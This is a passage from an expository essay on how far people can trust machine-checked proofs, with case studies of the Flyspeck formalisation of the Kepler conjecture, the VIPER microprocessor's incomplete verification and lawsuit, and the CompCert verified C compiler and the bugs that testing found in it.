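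The *Annals* also adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs, which is still on its *Editorial Board* page. The journal will consider such proofs if the theorem is exceptionally important. Referees check the human part in the traditional way, but they need not read the code line by line. They examine the authors' precautions against error: interval arithmetic against rounding errors, repeated calculations against computer faults, and consistency checks and "surveyable" code against programming mistakes. Their approval covers these precautions, not the result of the calculation. Code is surveyable if an interested person can readily check that it essentially works as claimed. This standard is much weaker than Tymoczko's for surveying a proof, but the Kepler code would still have had difficulty meeting it.

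### The gap in the main estimate

To prepare for a formal proof, Hales and his collaborators wrote a far more detailed version of the text, which they called the blueprint. In the process they found a gap in the *main estimate*, the most technically difficult part of the original text.

The main estimate concerns the regions that the graph marks out on a sphere around the central ball. The original proof relied on the claim that it was enough to consider regions bounded by a simple polygon, a single loop that never touches itself. Some regions have a separate cluster of vertices inside them, so their boundaries come in two pieces. The original proof dealt with such a cluster by sliding it around the sphere, without changing its shape, until a new edge could join it to something else. Sliding the cluster doesn't change the quantities in the estimate.

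But the vertices are the centres of balls of radius 1, so they have to stay at least 2 apart. The original proof did not rule out the possibility that the island would run into a ball on the far side of an edge before any new edge could form. In the 2010 revision, Hales and colleagues proved in about 13 pages that this never happens. They supposed that two centres on opposite sides of an edge had come to exactly 2 apart, and derived a contradiction in each possible case. In one case, an angle would have to be both less than and greater than 1.3 radians.

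The original claim was therefore true, but its proof was incomplete. The mistake is similar to Kempe's, since both proofs include a move without showing that nothing could interfere with it. People found the gap while writing out the argument in enough detail for a proof assistant to check later.

The revision also lists several pages of smaller errors. Many are misprints, but a misprint can matter in a proof that depends on exact bounds. One constant was printed as 0.2274 instead of 0.02274, the definitions of two others were missing from the published version, and some of the listed inequalities had typos. The proof also cited a theorem for a bound that did not follow from it, and the repair needed several new computer calculations. By the end of Flyspeck, the team had corrected hundreds of small errors, none of which overturned the result.

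The Java program also had a bug, and this time formalisation exposed it. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote the program in the logic of Isabelle and proved that their version finds every tame graph. The original list was complete, but its 5,128 entries included at most 2,771 different tame graphs. The bug was in code that used symmetry to save time. That code never ran in the original proof, so the published list was unaffected, but it ran for an early draft of the blueprint and made the program miss two graphs. Missing a graph leaves a gap in the proof, because every tame graph is a possible counterexample that the proof has to rule out, while an extra graph only adds computing time.

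### Writing the formal proof

Hales announced Flyspeck in January 2003. The name expands FPK, short for "Formal Proof of the Kepler conjecture". The team finished on 10 August 2014. The project took 20 work-years, as Hales had predicted, and most of its half a million lines of code were for HOL Light.

To spread the work, Hales divided the text into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash reward for each. About ten people contributed proofs, which they could write in any style as long as they added no axioms and ended with the agreed statement. Hales reran each submission before accepting it, and he points out that it did not matter who had proved a lemma or how.

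The team formalised a rewritten proof rather than the 1998 original. At one point Hales's revision of the original text had grown to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way to divide space, and Hales rewrote the proof around it. He also replaced the whole collection of nonlinear inequalities. Flyspeck therefore establishes the theorem without certifying the original text or code, a limitation it shares with Gonthier's formalisation of the four colour theorem.

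For the linear programs, the team used outside software to find answers, which HOL Light then checked. For example, suppose that x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5. Adding 1.42 times the second inequality to the first cancels y and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. The outside software finds the multiplier, 1.42, and HOL Light only checks the arithmetic. As with tactics in Lean, a bug in the search software cannot produce a false theorem. HOL Light checked 43,078 linear programs in about 15 hours.

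The nonlinear inequalities took much longer to verify. HOL Light did the interval arithmetic by logical inference, without the processor's floating-point operations, so the rounding modes that had complicated the original code no longer mattered. The team split the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces and checked them on Microsoft's cloud in about 5,000 processor hours. A second run at Radboud University in the Netherlands took about 9,370 processor hours and gave identical results.

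### The formal statement

HOL Light checked the steps of the proof, but people still had to decide whether the formal theorem stated the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is usually stated in terms of density, which is a limit of ratios of volumes, so a reader of a formal version would have to check the definitions of volume and of the limit. The team avoided needing either definition by stating the theorem in terms of the number of points.

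They took balls of radius 1 and represented a packing by the set V of their centres. V is a packing if any two distinct points in it are at least 2 apart. In ordinary mathematical notation, the formal statement is:

`for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, |V ∩ B(0, r)| ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²`

Here B(0, r) is a spherical container of radius r centred at the origin, and the vertical bars mean the number of points. Dividing by r³ gives the usual version. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so the left side becomes the total volume of the counted balls divided by the volume of the container. The right side becomes π/√18 + c/r, which approaches π/√18 as the container grows. Some counted balls stick out of the container and some uncounted ones stick into it, but the number of balls at the boundary grows only like r², so their effect on the density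 disappears in the limit.

The small details need as much care as the main formula. Without the condition r ≥ 1, the statement would be false, because a container around one centre always holds a point, however small the container is, while the right side shrinks to zero with r. The position of c matters even more. It comes after V and before r, so for each V, one value of c must work for containers of every size. If c could depend on r, the statement would be trivially true, because the container holds finitely many points and a large enough c would make the right side exceed that number. The formula would have looked almost the same, and HOL Light would have accepted a short proof of it.

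The statement also gives only an upper limit on density, so the reader has to know separately that the face-centred cubic packing reaches it. It does not cover whether other packings are equally dense. Infinitely many are, because the layers of balls can be stacked with different shifts.

The team made the basic definitions easier to check by proving that they have the expected properties. For instance, instead of reading HOL Light's definition of π, the reader can look at a theorem that bounds the difference between π/4 and the partial sums of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …. The bound shrinks to zero as the sum gets longer, so only one number can satisfy it. Similar theorems cover square roots, distance and the sizes of finite sets. Hales notes that the statement would have been even simpler with a large cube as the container, because π would have cancelled out.

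### Where the parts of the proof meet

The whole proof was too big for one run of HOL Light. The main run covers the text and the linear programs, and it ends with this theorem:

`the_nonlinear_inequalities ∧ import_tame_classification ⇒ the_kepler_conjecture`

In words, the theorem is that if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete, then the Kepler conjecture is true. The team proved the two hypotheses in other runs, so somebody has to confirm that those runs proved exactly what the theorem assumes. If either hypothesis were false, the theorem would still be valid but would not prove anything about packing balls. The repair of Fermat's Last Theorem that assumes every number is nonzero has this problem, because zero is a number.

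The nonlinear inequalities came from about 600 separate HOL Light sessions. HOL Light normally does not accept a theorem from another session without its proof, because the same name could mean different things in the two sessions. The team wrote a modified version that accepts a theorem if its history (all the definitions, types and axioms behind it) matches. The program compares histories by converting each one to text and computing a short fingerprint called an MD5 hash. This protects very well against accidents but less well against sabotage, because researchers have known since 2004 how to construct different texts with the same MD5 hash. The team used the modified version only to combine the inequalities.

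The list of tame graphs was a harder problem because Bauer and Nipkow had worked in Isabelle, which let them run the search as an ordinary program and use its result as a theorem. HOL Light's kernel does not allow this, so the team could not import the proof directly. Hales translated the statement and all its definitions by hand, and the HOL Light theorem takes the translated statement as an assumption. The official account by Hales and colleagues calls this translation the project's "single greatest vulnerability to error", but adds that the work was rote and needed no mathematical reasoning. However, both systems generated their lists of graphs from the same file.

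Only some translation errors would be dangerous. If the HOL Light definition of "tame" were stricter than the Isabelle one, the hypothesis would be weaker than the theorem proved in Isabelle, so it would still be true. HOL Light would also have checked that every counterexample meets the stricter definition. But if the HOL Light definition were looser, the hypothesis would be stronger than the Isabelle theorem and might be false. Similarly, extra graphs in the HOL Light list would be harmless, but a missing one could invalidate the result. An auditor comparing the two versions should therefore look hardest for conditions and graphs that the translation dropped.

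### Adams's case for auditing

Adams, who works on proof assistants, argued that nobody should accept a large formal proof just because its files run without errors. He proposed a *proof audit*, in which an independent expert builds a case that the project proved the theorem, much as engineers build a safety case for critical equipment. The auditor should assume malicious intent rather than rely on innocent mistakes being unlikely. Flyspeck's human contributors had a motive to cut corners because of the cash rewards. The Lean manual now recommends the same attitude toward unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

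Adams sorted the possible doubts into six classes. The right-hand column shows how his procedure deals with each.

| Reason for doubt | How it could arise | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| The result does not reproduce | The files fail to run, or the claimed theorem never appears | Reruns the project and finds the final theorem |
| The formal statement is wrong | A definition, perhaps deep in a library, has an unexpected meaning | Reads the theorem and every definition behind it |
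| The axioms are inconsistent | Someone added an axiom that contradicts the others | Lists the axioms and reviews them |
| An inference is unsound | The kernel has a bug, or a proof file gets around it | Replays the recorded steps in a more trustworthy system |
| The display is misleading | The formula on the screen differs from the one in memory | Uses a system with an unambiguous display and checks its settings |
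| Separate sessions do not fit together | Two sessions define the same term differently | Brings all the sessions into one |

HOL Light had known weaknesses in several of these classes. In its notation, `!y.` means "for all y", but a user could name a variable `!y. y`. The harmless theorem that something equals this variable would then appear on screen as the absurd claim that some x equals every y. A more serious weakness came from OCaml, the language in which HOL Light proofs are written. OCaml has an undocumented function that makes the computer treat any data as any type, and a contributor could use it to pass off an ordinary formula as a proved theorem.

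Adams demonstrated this with a puzzle early in his paper. He printed what looked like a typical page from Flyspeck, but he had altered it so that HOL Light accepted a false trigonometric formula. The trick relied on a short line defining `x` and on a function called `eval`, which was already in the project's files and used OCaml's loophole. Together they created a fake theorem that x⁴ = x² for every x. Searching for `eval` would have turned up more than 30 unrelated uses of the name, and an auditor would be unlikely to spot the trick in half a million lines.

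Under Adams's procedure, the auditor therefore does not read the proof files. The auditor first reruns the project and identifies its final theorem. A modified version of the proof assistant then records each basic logical step, and a second, more trustworthy system replays the recording. The recording contains no OCaml code, so tricks like the one in the puzzle cannot run. The doctored page would have failed even earlier, at the recording stage. Finally, the auditor examines the second system's display settings, its axioms, and the theorem with all its definitions. Hales and colleagues add that a trained user of the proof assistants can do most of this work, and that specialised mathematical knowledge matters for a small part of it.

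### What the partial audit covered

Adams tried the procedure on the text part of Flyspeck. Rerunning that part took about 3.5 hours, and recording the steps took about 7. He then replayed the recording in HOL Zero, which took about 6 hours, and in a bare copy of HOL Light, which took just over half an hour. HOL Zero is a small proof assistant that Adams designed for checking other systems' proofs, and he offered $100 to anyone who found a flaw in its logic or display.

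Both systems accepted the proof and displayed the same theorem as the original project, and HOL Zero's list of axioms had not grown. Adams then read the formal statement and the definition of a packing and found that they had the intended meaning. This is strong evidence that the text part has no faulty steps, because both systems would have had to accept a fault that did not depend on OCaml code. Hales and colleagues write that the replay in HOL Zero "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof", but this is fair only for the part that Adams replayed.

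The theorem he audited had three hypotheses instead of two, because he left out the linear programs as well as the nonlinear inequalities and the list of tame graphs. He did not review the hypotheses, which expand into enormous formulas, so the audit did not cover the translation from Isabelle or the matching of the 600 sessions, where the project relied most on people. In the statement itself, he did not read the definitions of a ball, of distance or of the number of points in a set. He also assumed that counting centres gives the same density as measuring volumes. He pointed out that this could not be a proper audit because he had worked on Flyspeck himself.

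Hales reports that the Flyspeck team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee each checked all the parts of the project by rerunning them, including the long calculations. As with the four colour programs, reruns cannot catch a mistake that every run shares, such as a mistranslated definition.

Adams thought a full audit was feasible but would need new work. Someone would have to redo the list of tame graphs so that a HOL system could record every step, and combining the 600 sessions into one might take a month of computing. If that proved impossible, people would have to review the places where the parts of the proof connect, especially the translation between Isabelle and HOL Light.

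In 2022 Hales still called the hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". In 2018, Freek Wiedijk had automatically translated the Isabelle definitions into OCaml, and John Harrison, HOL Light's creator, had converted the result, partly by hand, into HOL Light definitions. Alexey Solovyev's experiments suggested that HOL Light could then check the list in about 3,000 hours. None of this work was published, and Hales noted that someone still needed to check whether Harrison's translation agreed with his own.

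## The VIPER microprocessor and the meaning of "proved"

The weakest part of Flyspeck was a hand translation between two proof assistants. The checking of VIPER, a British microprocessor of the 1980s, involved several such translations. There was also a gap between the mathematics and what VIPER's sellers advertised, which was a proof about a physical chip. Flyspeck had no such gap because its theorem, about packing balls, is purely mathematical.

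VIPER stands for "Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability". John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed it at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory, for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations, where a fault could kill people. MacKenzie (1996) explains in *Knowing Machines* that engineers cannot test a chip on every combination of inputs and internal states. Installing three identical chips doesn't protect against a design error, because all three share it. The team therefore kept VIPER simple, made it stop whenever it detected an error, and set out to prove its design correct.

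*New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and promotional material advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. Kershaw (1989) wrote in *Dependable systems using 'VIPER'* that "a complete chain of proof exists" between the specification and the gate-level designs.

### The chain of descriptions

The chain was meant to connect four descriptions of the chip, each more detailed than the one before:

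- The *top-level specification* gives the contents of the memory and registers after each instruction, given their contents before it.
- The *major-state machine* divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic.
- The *block model* describes the main components, including the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), and the connections between them.
- The *gate-level design* lists the logic gates that the manufacturers put on the chip.

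RSRE hired the University of Cambridge to check the upper links by machine. Avra Cohn did the work in HOL, a forerunner of HOL Light. The table shows how far the checking of each link had progressed when Cohn's work ended.

| Link | What people did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major state | Cohn completed a machine-checked proof | Any check of the arithmetic |
| Major state to block model | Nobody attempted a proof | The whole link |
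| Top level to block model | Cohn derived the block model's behaviour in HOL | A proof that it matches the top level |
| Block model to gates | RSRE simulated more than 6,000 test patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case |
| Gates to chip | Manufacturers made chips, and engineers tested them | Logic cannot supply this link |

### What Cohn proved

Cullyer had already proved the first link with pencil and paper in three weeks. Cohn's version took six months and more than a million steps of inference. She found errors in the major-state machine, so Cullyer's proof that it matched the specification could not have been right. For example, the chip is supposed to check that each instruction it fetches is legal, but the major-state machine checked the previous instruction instead. Cohn corrected the errors and completed the proof.

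The completed proof does not show that the ALU's operations are correct. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989) explains that both descriptions use the same expression for the ALU, and the proof never evaluates it. If that expression had made the chip subtract when told to add, the proof would still have succeeded. Cohn then tried to connect the top level directly to the block model, so the project's only complete proof was not part of the chain between them.

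RSRE had supplied the block model partly as formal definitions and partly as a drawing. Cohn had to combine them into one formal description and guessed some of the connections from matching names. Her first attempt swapped the names of two lines. HOL accepted the description, and Cohn derived plausible-looking results from it before she noticed the mistake during an unsystematic inspection. HOL could not have detected the mistake because the drawing was not written in logic.

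Cohn used the corrected description to derive the effect of every type of instruction, in about seven million steps. She still had to prove that these effects matched the top-level specification. For addition, the specification extends two 32-bit numbers to 33 bits, adds them and keeps the last 32 bits of the result. The block model does the same without extending the numbers first. The results agree because the last 32 bits of a sum depend only on the last 32 bits of the numbers added.

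Other cases were harder, and HOL had no library of facts about strings of bits. Cohn stopped there, partly because the remaining work would have taken a lot of effort for little research interest. She gave her results to the designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors. But she warned that some of the arithmetic, especially additions, subtractions and comparisons, was "neither obviously correct nor incorrect".

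### What Brock and Hunt found missing

NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a Texas company that had verified a processor design of its own and was in that sense a rival. The review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), drew on technical documents and interviews with the designers and the Cambridge team.

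They looked closely at the link from the block model to the gates, where RSRE had used a method called *intelligent exhaustion*. An AND gate with 32 inputs, for example, outputs 1 only if every input is 1. Trying every combination would take more than four billion tests. But a single 0 makes the output 0 whatever the other inputs are, so an engineer can put a 0 in one position and mark the rest "unknown". Thirty-two such patterns, plus one with all 1s, cover every combination.

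The method is equivalent to testing every case if the patterns cover every case, but RSRE never proved that VIPER's patterns did. Appel and Haken's proof would have had the same gap if they had not shown that their list of configurations was unavoidable. Intelligent exhaustion also works badly for arithmetic, because the number of patterns grows exponentially with the length of the numbers. RSRE therefore tested the 32-bit ALU as eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the circuitry that joined them.

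The simulations used a version of the block model written in ELLA, a circuit-description language, while Cohn's work started from a hand translation of the ELLA version. Nobody had proved that the two versions described the same chip. The overview *VIPER project* also reports that most of the project's problems arose at the boundaries between formalisms.

Even a complete chain of proofs would not have covered some of VIPER's safety features, because the top-level specification left them out. The specification assumed that nobody reset the chip and that the memory always responded in time, so it could not be used to prove that VIPER stopped correctly when the memory failed. It also did not define the chip's addition as addition of signed whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed whole number that fits in 32 bits, should trigger the overflow signal, but a programmer could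 not prove this from the specification because it did not define which numbers fit.

Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had been verified "in the traditional hardware engineering sense" but not formally. Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft of their report. In a foreword to the report, Kershaw acknowledged that the proof was incomplete and said that RSRE had replaced intelligent exhaustion because it depended too much on human diligence. In August 1989, RSRE used a new tool to recheck the gates of a later version of the chip. The tool confirmed everything except some comparison circuits, which had too many inputs for it.

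None of this means that the design was wrong. Intelligent exhaustion had caught errors in early gate-level designs that ordinary simulation would probably have missed. The errors that Cohn found in the specifications do not seem to have reached the chips, which were already in production when she started. But this was apparently because the manufacturers worked from different documents, so her proofs were little evidence about what they had built.

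### The lawsuit

Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had licensed VIPER technology from the ministry in 1988 and marketed it. Cohn delivered her critical report to RSRE that May, but Charter said it did not see her findings until mid-1989, according to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Teknis, an Australian company that was using VIPER to control railway crossings, also threatened legal action.

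VIPER was selling badly for other reasons too. It was too slow and simple for many uses, and customers were reluctant to give up chips whose bugs they already knew. In 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected to see VIPER in critical military equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). In May 1991 another minister said that no safety-critical system under the ministry's control used it.

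Charter sued the ministry in the High Court in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case, and Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so no court ruled on it. Hansard (1991) records the ministry's position that there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved, and that nobody had found an error in the design.

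MacKenzie thinks the court would have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. After the case collapsed, Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, defended VIPER on this point, arguing that if only formal proofs counted, "most of mathematics is unproven and unprovable". This is a fair objection to a very strict definition, but it doesn't justify the claims made for VIPER, because a referee for an ordinary mathematics journal would also reject a case check if nobody had shown that it covered all the cases. So a judge might have been able to settle the matter without choosing between definitions.

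The ministry chose the stricter standard for its own purchases. In its interim rules for safety-critical software, issued in April 1991, it distinguished a formal proof from a "rigorous argument" of the kind found in scientific papers, and preferred the formal proof.

### Do program proofs get enough checking?

Computer scientists had been arguing about such proofs since the 1970s. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because it has survived being explained to colleagues, simplified, generalised and used in other work, not just because someone has written down a proof. They argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for this, so people must believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They added that real programs keep changing and have very complicated specifications.

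Some critics replied that whether a theorem follows from the axioms doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. That is true, but people still need a way to find out whether it does. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, called the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Yet he agreed that long formal proofs were unconvincing, and he wanted short proofs that people could understand.

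Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, answered the paper in *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but offered a false choice between ignoring verification and accepting the claims of its most naive supporters. Pomerantz (1979), in another *Letter to the Editor*, did take the paper as a reason to ignore verification, and was grateful for its explanation of why a business computing manager like him need not look for formal proofs of his programs.

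VIPER supports part of each side's case. Few people would want to read a proof like Cullyer's hand proof, and its error remained until Cohn redid the work in HOL. De Millo and his colleagues were right that such proofs get little scrutiny, but a machine could check the individual steps. It could not catch the swapped line names or the untested coverage, which people had to find. Brock and Hunt found the gaps in the chain by asking what each link connected and whether anyone had finished it, which did not require reading a million inferences.

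Cohn also discussed how outsiders could trust the inferences themselves. She relayed the computer scientist Keith Hanna's suggestion that verifiers agree on a standard format for proofs, so that a program at another site could recheck them. Lean's independent checkers now recheck proofs in this way.

### Can anyone prove that a chip is correct?

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish how a program behaves on an abstract machine, because definitions fix everything that such a machine does. People can only find out whether a physical machine behaves the same way by observing it, and never with complete certainty. Fetzer was concerned with the machine that the proof is about, not, as Tymoczko had been, with the computer that carries out the proof.

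Verification researchers protested that Fetzer was attacking a claim nobody in the field made. Specialists may have known not to make it, but VIPER's promotional material claimed a proof about "the chip". Kershaw wrote in his foreword that "ultimately physics makes its own rules", and accepted that Fetzer was right about physical devices, which wear out and break.

Fetzer's argument applies equally to an engineer's calculations for a bridge, so it does not make such proofs useless. Kershaw explained how proof and physical safeguards can complement each other. Later VIPER chips could run in pairs that stopped if their results differed, which guards against one chip breaking down but not against a design error that both share. A proof about the design can rule out such errors, as long as the model is accurate.

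Cohn also argued that nobody can prove that a specification captures what its designers intended, because those intentions exist only in their heads. She said she was not an expert in reliability, but guessed that proofs of abstract designs still contributed little to the safety of real systems compared with staff training, communication and mechanical parts.

She wanted anyone who called a device "verified" to say which descriptions the proof connected, which behaviours it left out and what conditions it assumed. By that standard, VIPER's sellers could have advertised a proof that the major-state machine matched the top-level specification, but they would have had to say that the proof did not check the arithmetic or cover resets or memory failures.

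## CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof

VIPER's designers had a chain of descriptions but never finished proving that each one matched the next. CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, has a longer chain, and every link between its formal descriptions has a machine-checked proof. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler bug can silently turn a correct program into an incorrect one (*miscompilation*). A proof about the source code then loses its value, because the processor runs only the translation.

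Xavier Leroy of the French research institute INRIA started CompCert with software such as aircraft controls in mind. His 2009 paper *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a version that compiled a large subset of C for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. Leroy wrote the proved parts of the compiler in the language of the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), which let him prove theorems about the compiler's own code.

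### The theorem

CompCert's theorem is about *observable behaviour*, which means the inputs and outputs of a program and whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong. Running time and memory use don't count. Let S be a source program and C the compiled program, and write S ⇓ B if S can run with behaviour B. In Leroy's notation, lightly adapted, the theorem is:

`if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B`

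`Comp(S) = OK(C)` means that the compiler accepts the source program S and produces the compiled program C. S is *safe* if it can never perform an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. If S is safe, C does only what S allows.

The implication holds in only one direction because C leaves some choices to the compiler. Suppose a function takes two arguments, and evaluating one prints "a" while evaluating the other prints "b". C does not fix the order, so the source allows both "ab" and "ba". A compiled program that always prints "ab" is correct, even though it has fewer possible behaviours than the source.

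Both hypotheses limit what the theorem guarantees. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so users have to test whether CompCert compiles the programs they need. The theorem also guarantees nothing for an unsafe source program. Somebody has to establish safety separately, usually with another analysis tool. If they also prove that the source program meets a specification, the theorem implies that the compiled program meets it too.

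### The proof, pass by pass

The CompCert manual describes 15 *passes*, or stages of translation, through eight intermediate languages. Each language has a *formal semantics*, a mathematical definition of how its programs behave, and each pass has its own proof. If an intermediate program I does only what the source program S allows, and the compiled code C does only what I allows, then C does only what S allows. The proofs therefore combine into one theorem about the whole sequence.

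The final theorem doesn't mention the intermediate languages. An auditor needs to check the definitions of C and assembly language, but a strange definition of an intermediate language would do no harm as long as the proofs on both sides of it succeeded. The 2009 version had 42,000 lines of Coq, of which about 76 per cent was proof, 14 per cent was the compiler itself and 10 per cent defined the languages. The definition of the source language took only 1,100 lines.

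To prove a pass correct, Leroy used a *simulation*, a relation between the states of the original program and those of the transformed program. Whenever the original takes a step, the transformed program must be able to take steps that have the same visible effects and restore the relation. If the two programs start in related states, they remain in related states for the whole run. This shows that the compiled program can do what the source does, and because compiled programs are deterministic, it cannot do anything else.

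The difficulty lies in choosing the relation. In the pass called *register allocation*, for example, the original program can use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage. The pass assigns each temporary to a register or to a place in memory, and two temporaries can share a place if the program never needs both at once. The relation cannot require every temporary to match the contents of its place, because two temporaries with different values may share one. Leroy required a match only for *live* temporaries, whose current values the program might still read:

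`R(r) = R′(φ(r)) for every temporary r that is live at this point`

Here R(r) is the value of r in the original program, φ(r) is the place assigned to r, and R′ gives the contents of each place in the new program. With this relation, the rest of the proof was a routine check of each kind of instruction.

### Checking an answer from unproved code

Choosing the places is a graph colouring problem, like the one behind the four colour theorem. The temporaries are vertices, edges join temporaries that cannot share a place, and the places are the colours. Good colouring methods are hard to prove correct, so Leroy used unproved OCaml code for this step. He then wrote a simple checker and proved it correct in Coq. The checker checks that temporaries joined by an edge have different places, that no temporary uses a register it must avoid, and that whole numbers and floating-point numbers go in the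 right kinds of register. If any test fails, compilation stops.

A bug in the colouring code can therefore stop a program from compiling, but it cannot make the compiler produce incorrect code. Flyspeck divided the work in the same way for its linear programs. Leroy showed that the method also works for a whole compiler. If a proved checker compares each source program with its translation and rejects any translation it cannot confirm, the compiler and checker together satisfy the same theorem as a proved compiler.

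### What random testing found

The proof assumes that the definitions of C and assembly language are right, so tests of the running compiler provide separate evidence. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, presented Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared checksums of the variables' final values. A compiler whose checksum differed from the others was probably wrong.

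This works only if each test program has a single correct result. The C standard of the time had 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where compilers may choose between permitted options. Csmith had to avoid the undefined kinds and ensure that the compilers' choices did not affect the result. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

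CompCert was no exception at first. In one test, a function with an unsigned whole number `x` as its input returned the value of this comparison:

`-1 <= (1 && x)`

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. The code that CompCert 1.6 generated returned 0. An unsigned comparison would give this result because it treats −1 as the largest 32-bit number. The bug and five others like it were in the *front end*, the unproved code that turns the text of a program into the formal object S. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's automatic conversions between number types.

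Two other bugs appeared at the opposite end of the compiler, in the PowerPC assembly code it produced. One instruction had an offset of −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for the offset, which can go no lower than −32,768. CompCert's model of the PowerPC omitted this limit because the developers relied on the assembler, which converts assembly language to machine code, to reject out-of-range values. The assembler did reject them, so no wrong program resulted.

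Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's *middle end*, where compilers do most of their optimising, but found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only one in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing. This is good evidence for the proved passes, because the team had designed and tuned Csmith to expose middle-end bugs. However, Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, and each test was a self-contained program.

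John Regehr, a member of the Csmith team, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and found no miscompilation. With their optimisers turned off, GCC failed once in the two million tests and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, never failed. This result alone therefore did not distinguish CompCert from the unoptimised compilers, though CompCert produced faster code. Regehr expected GCC and Clang to miscompile a few programs with optimisation on. Leroy replied that Csmith had also found cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error, which the theorem allows.

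In *claude c compiler*, Regehr used a similar tool on CCC, an AI-written C compiler with no proof, and found that it miscompiled many programs. CompCert differs from CCC in having a proof, but also in having had many years of use and repair.

### Two files that printed 2

Programmers usually split a large C program into many files. The compiler translates each file separately, and a program called a *linker* joins the results. CompCert had long supported this, but until 2016 its theorem covered only a complete program in a single file. Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, set out to prove a version for several files, and found that CompCert 2.4 miscompiled some programs of this kind. Seoul National University's project page gives an example, shown here without its routine lines. The first file is `a.c`:

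```
int x;
extern int* const xptr;
int main() {
    x = 1;
    *xptr = 0;
    printf("%d\n", x + x);
}
```

The second file is `b.c`:

```
extern int x;
int* const xptr = &x;
```

The pointer `xptr` holds a memory address, which `b.c` sets to the address of `x`. The program in `a.c` sets `x` to 1, then writes 0 to the address in `xptr`. This changes `x` to 0, so the program should print 0. When CompCert 2.4 compiled the files, the program printed 2.

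CompCert compiled `a.c` without access to `b.c`. The word `const` means that the program never changes `xptr` after giving it an initial value, and `extern` means that another file may supply that value. CompCert's *value analysis*, which works out what each variable can contain, accounted for `const` but not `extern`. Because `a.c` gave `xptr` no initial value, the analysis treated it as permanently empty. An empty pointer cannot point to `x`, so CompCert treated `x` as still being 1 and replaced `x + x` with 2.

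If `a.c` had been the whole program, this reasoning would have been sound, because nothing could have given `xptr` a value. The original theorem was therefore true and its proof was valid, but people were using CompCert in a way that the theorem did not cover. Kang and colleagues found the false assumption when they tried to prove the wider statement:

`if C(sᵢ) = tᵢ for every i, then Behav(s₁ ∘ … ∘ sₙ) ⊇ Behav(t₁ ∘ … ∘ tₙ)`

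Here C is the compiler, each s is a source file and each t is its translation. The symbol ∘ means linking, and Behav gives the set of possible behaviours. The statement means that the linked translations can behave only in ways that the linked source files allow.

For 13 of the 19 passes CompCert had at the time, linking files and then transforming them gives the same result as transforming them and then linking. The old proofs for these passes carried over easily. The other six needed more work, mainly to show that their analyses were *monotone*. An analysis is monotone if its conclusions from part of a program may be weaker than those from the whole program, but never stronger. The value analysis was not monotone, because its conclusion about `xptr` from `a.c` alone was stronger than it would have been from both files.

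The repair was to ignore `const` on variables that another file may define, and CompCert 2.5 adopted it in June 2015. The whole project took less than two person-months and added about 2 per cent to the Coq code. A stronger version, which lets users choose different optimisations for each file, added about 3 per cent. CompCert 2.7 extended its own theorem to separately compiled files in June 2016, according to the change log quoted by Seoul National University. That theorem still does not cover files compiled with other compilers.

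### A false axiom

The same project exposed a false axiom. CompCert turned some operations, such as converting a floating-point number to a 64-bit whole number, into calls to helper functions, which an OCaml function called `get_helpers` looked up. An axiom in the Coq code stated that whenever `get_helpers` succeeded, the user's program defined no functions with the helpers' names. But `get_helpers` never checked this.

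Kang and colleagues wrote a program that defined a function with the same name as one of CompCert's helper functions and made it always return 3. When the program converted 5.0 to a whole number, it printed 3. The C standard reserves such names, so the test program was not safe and CompCert was technically allowed to produce any result.

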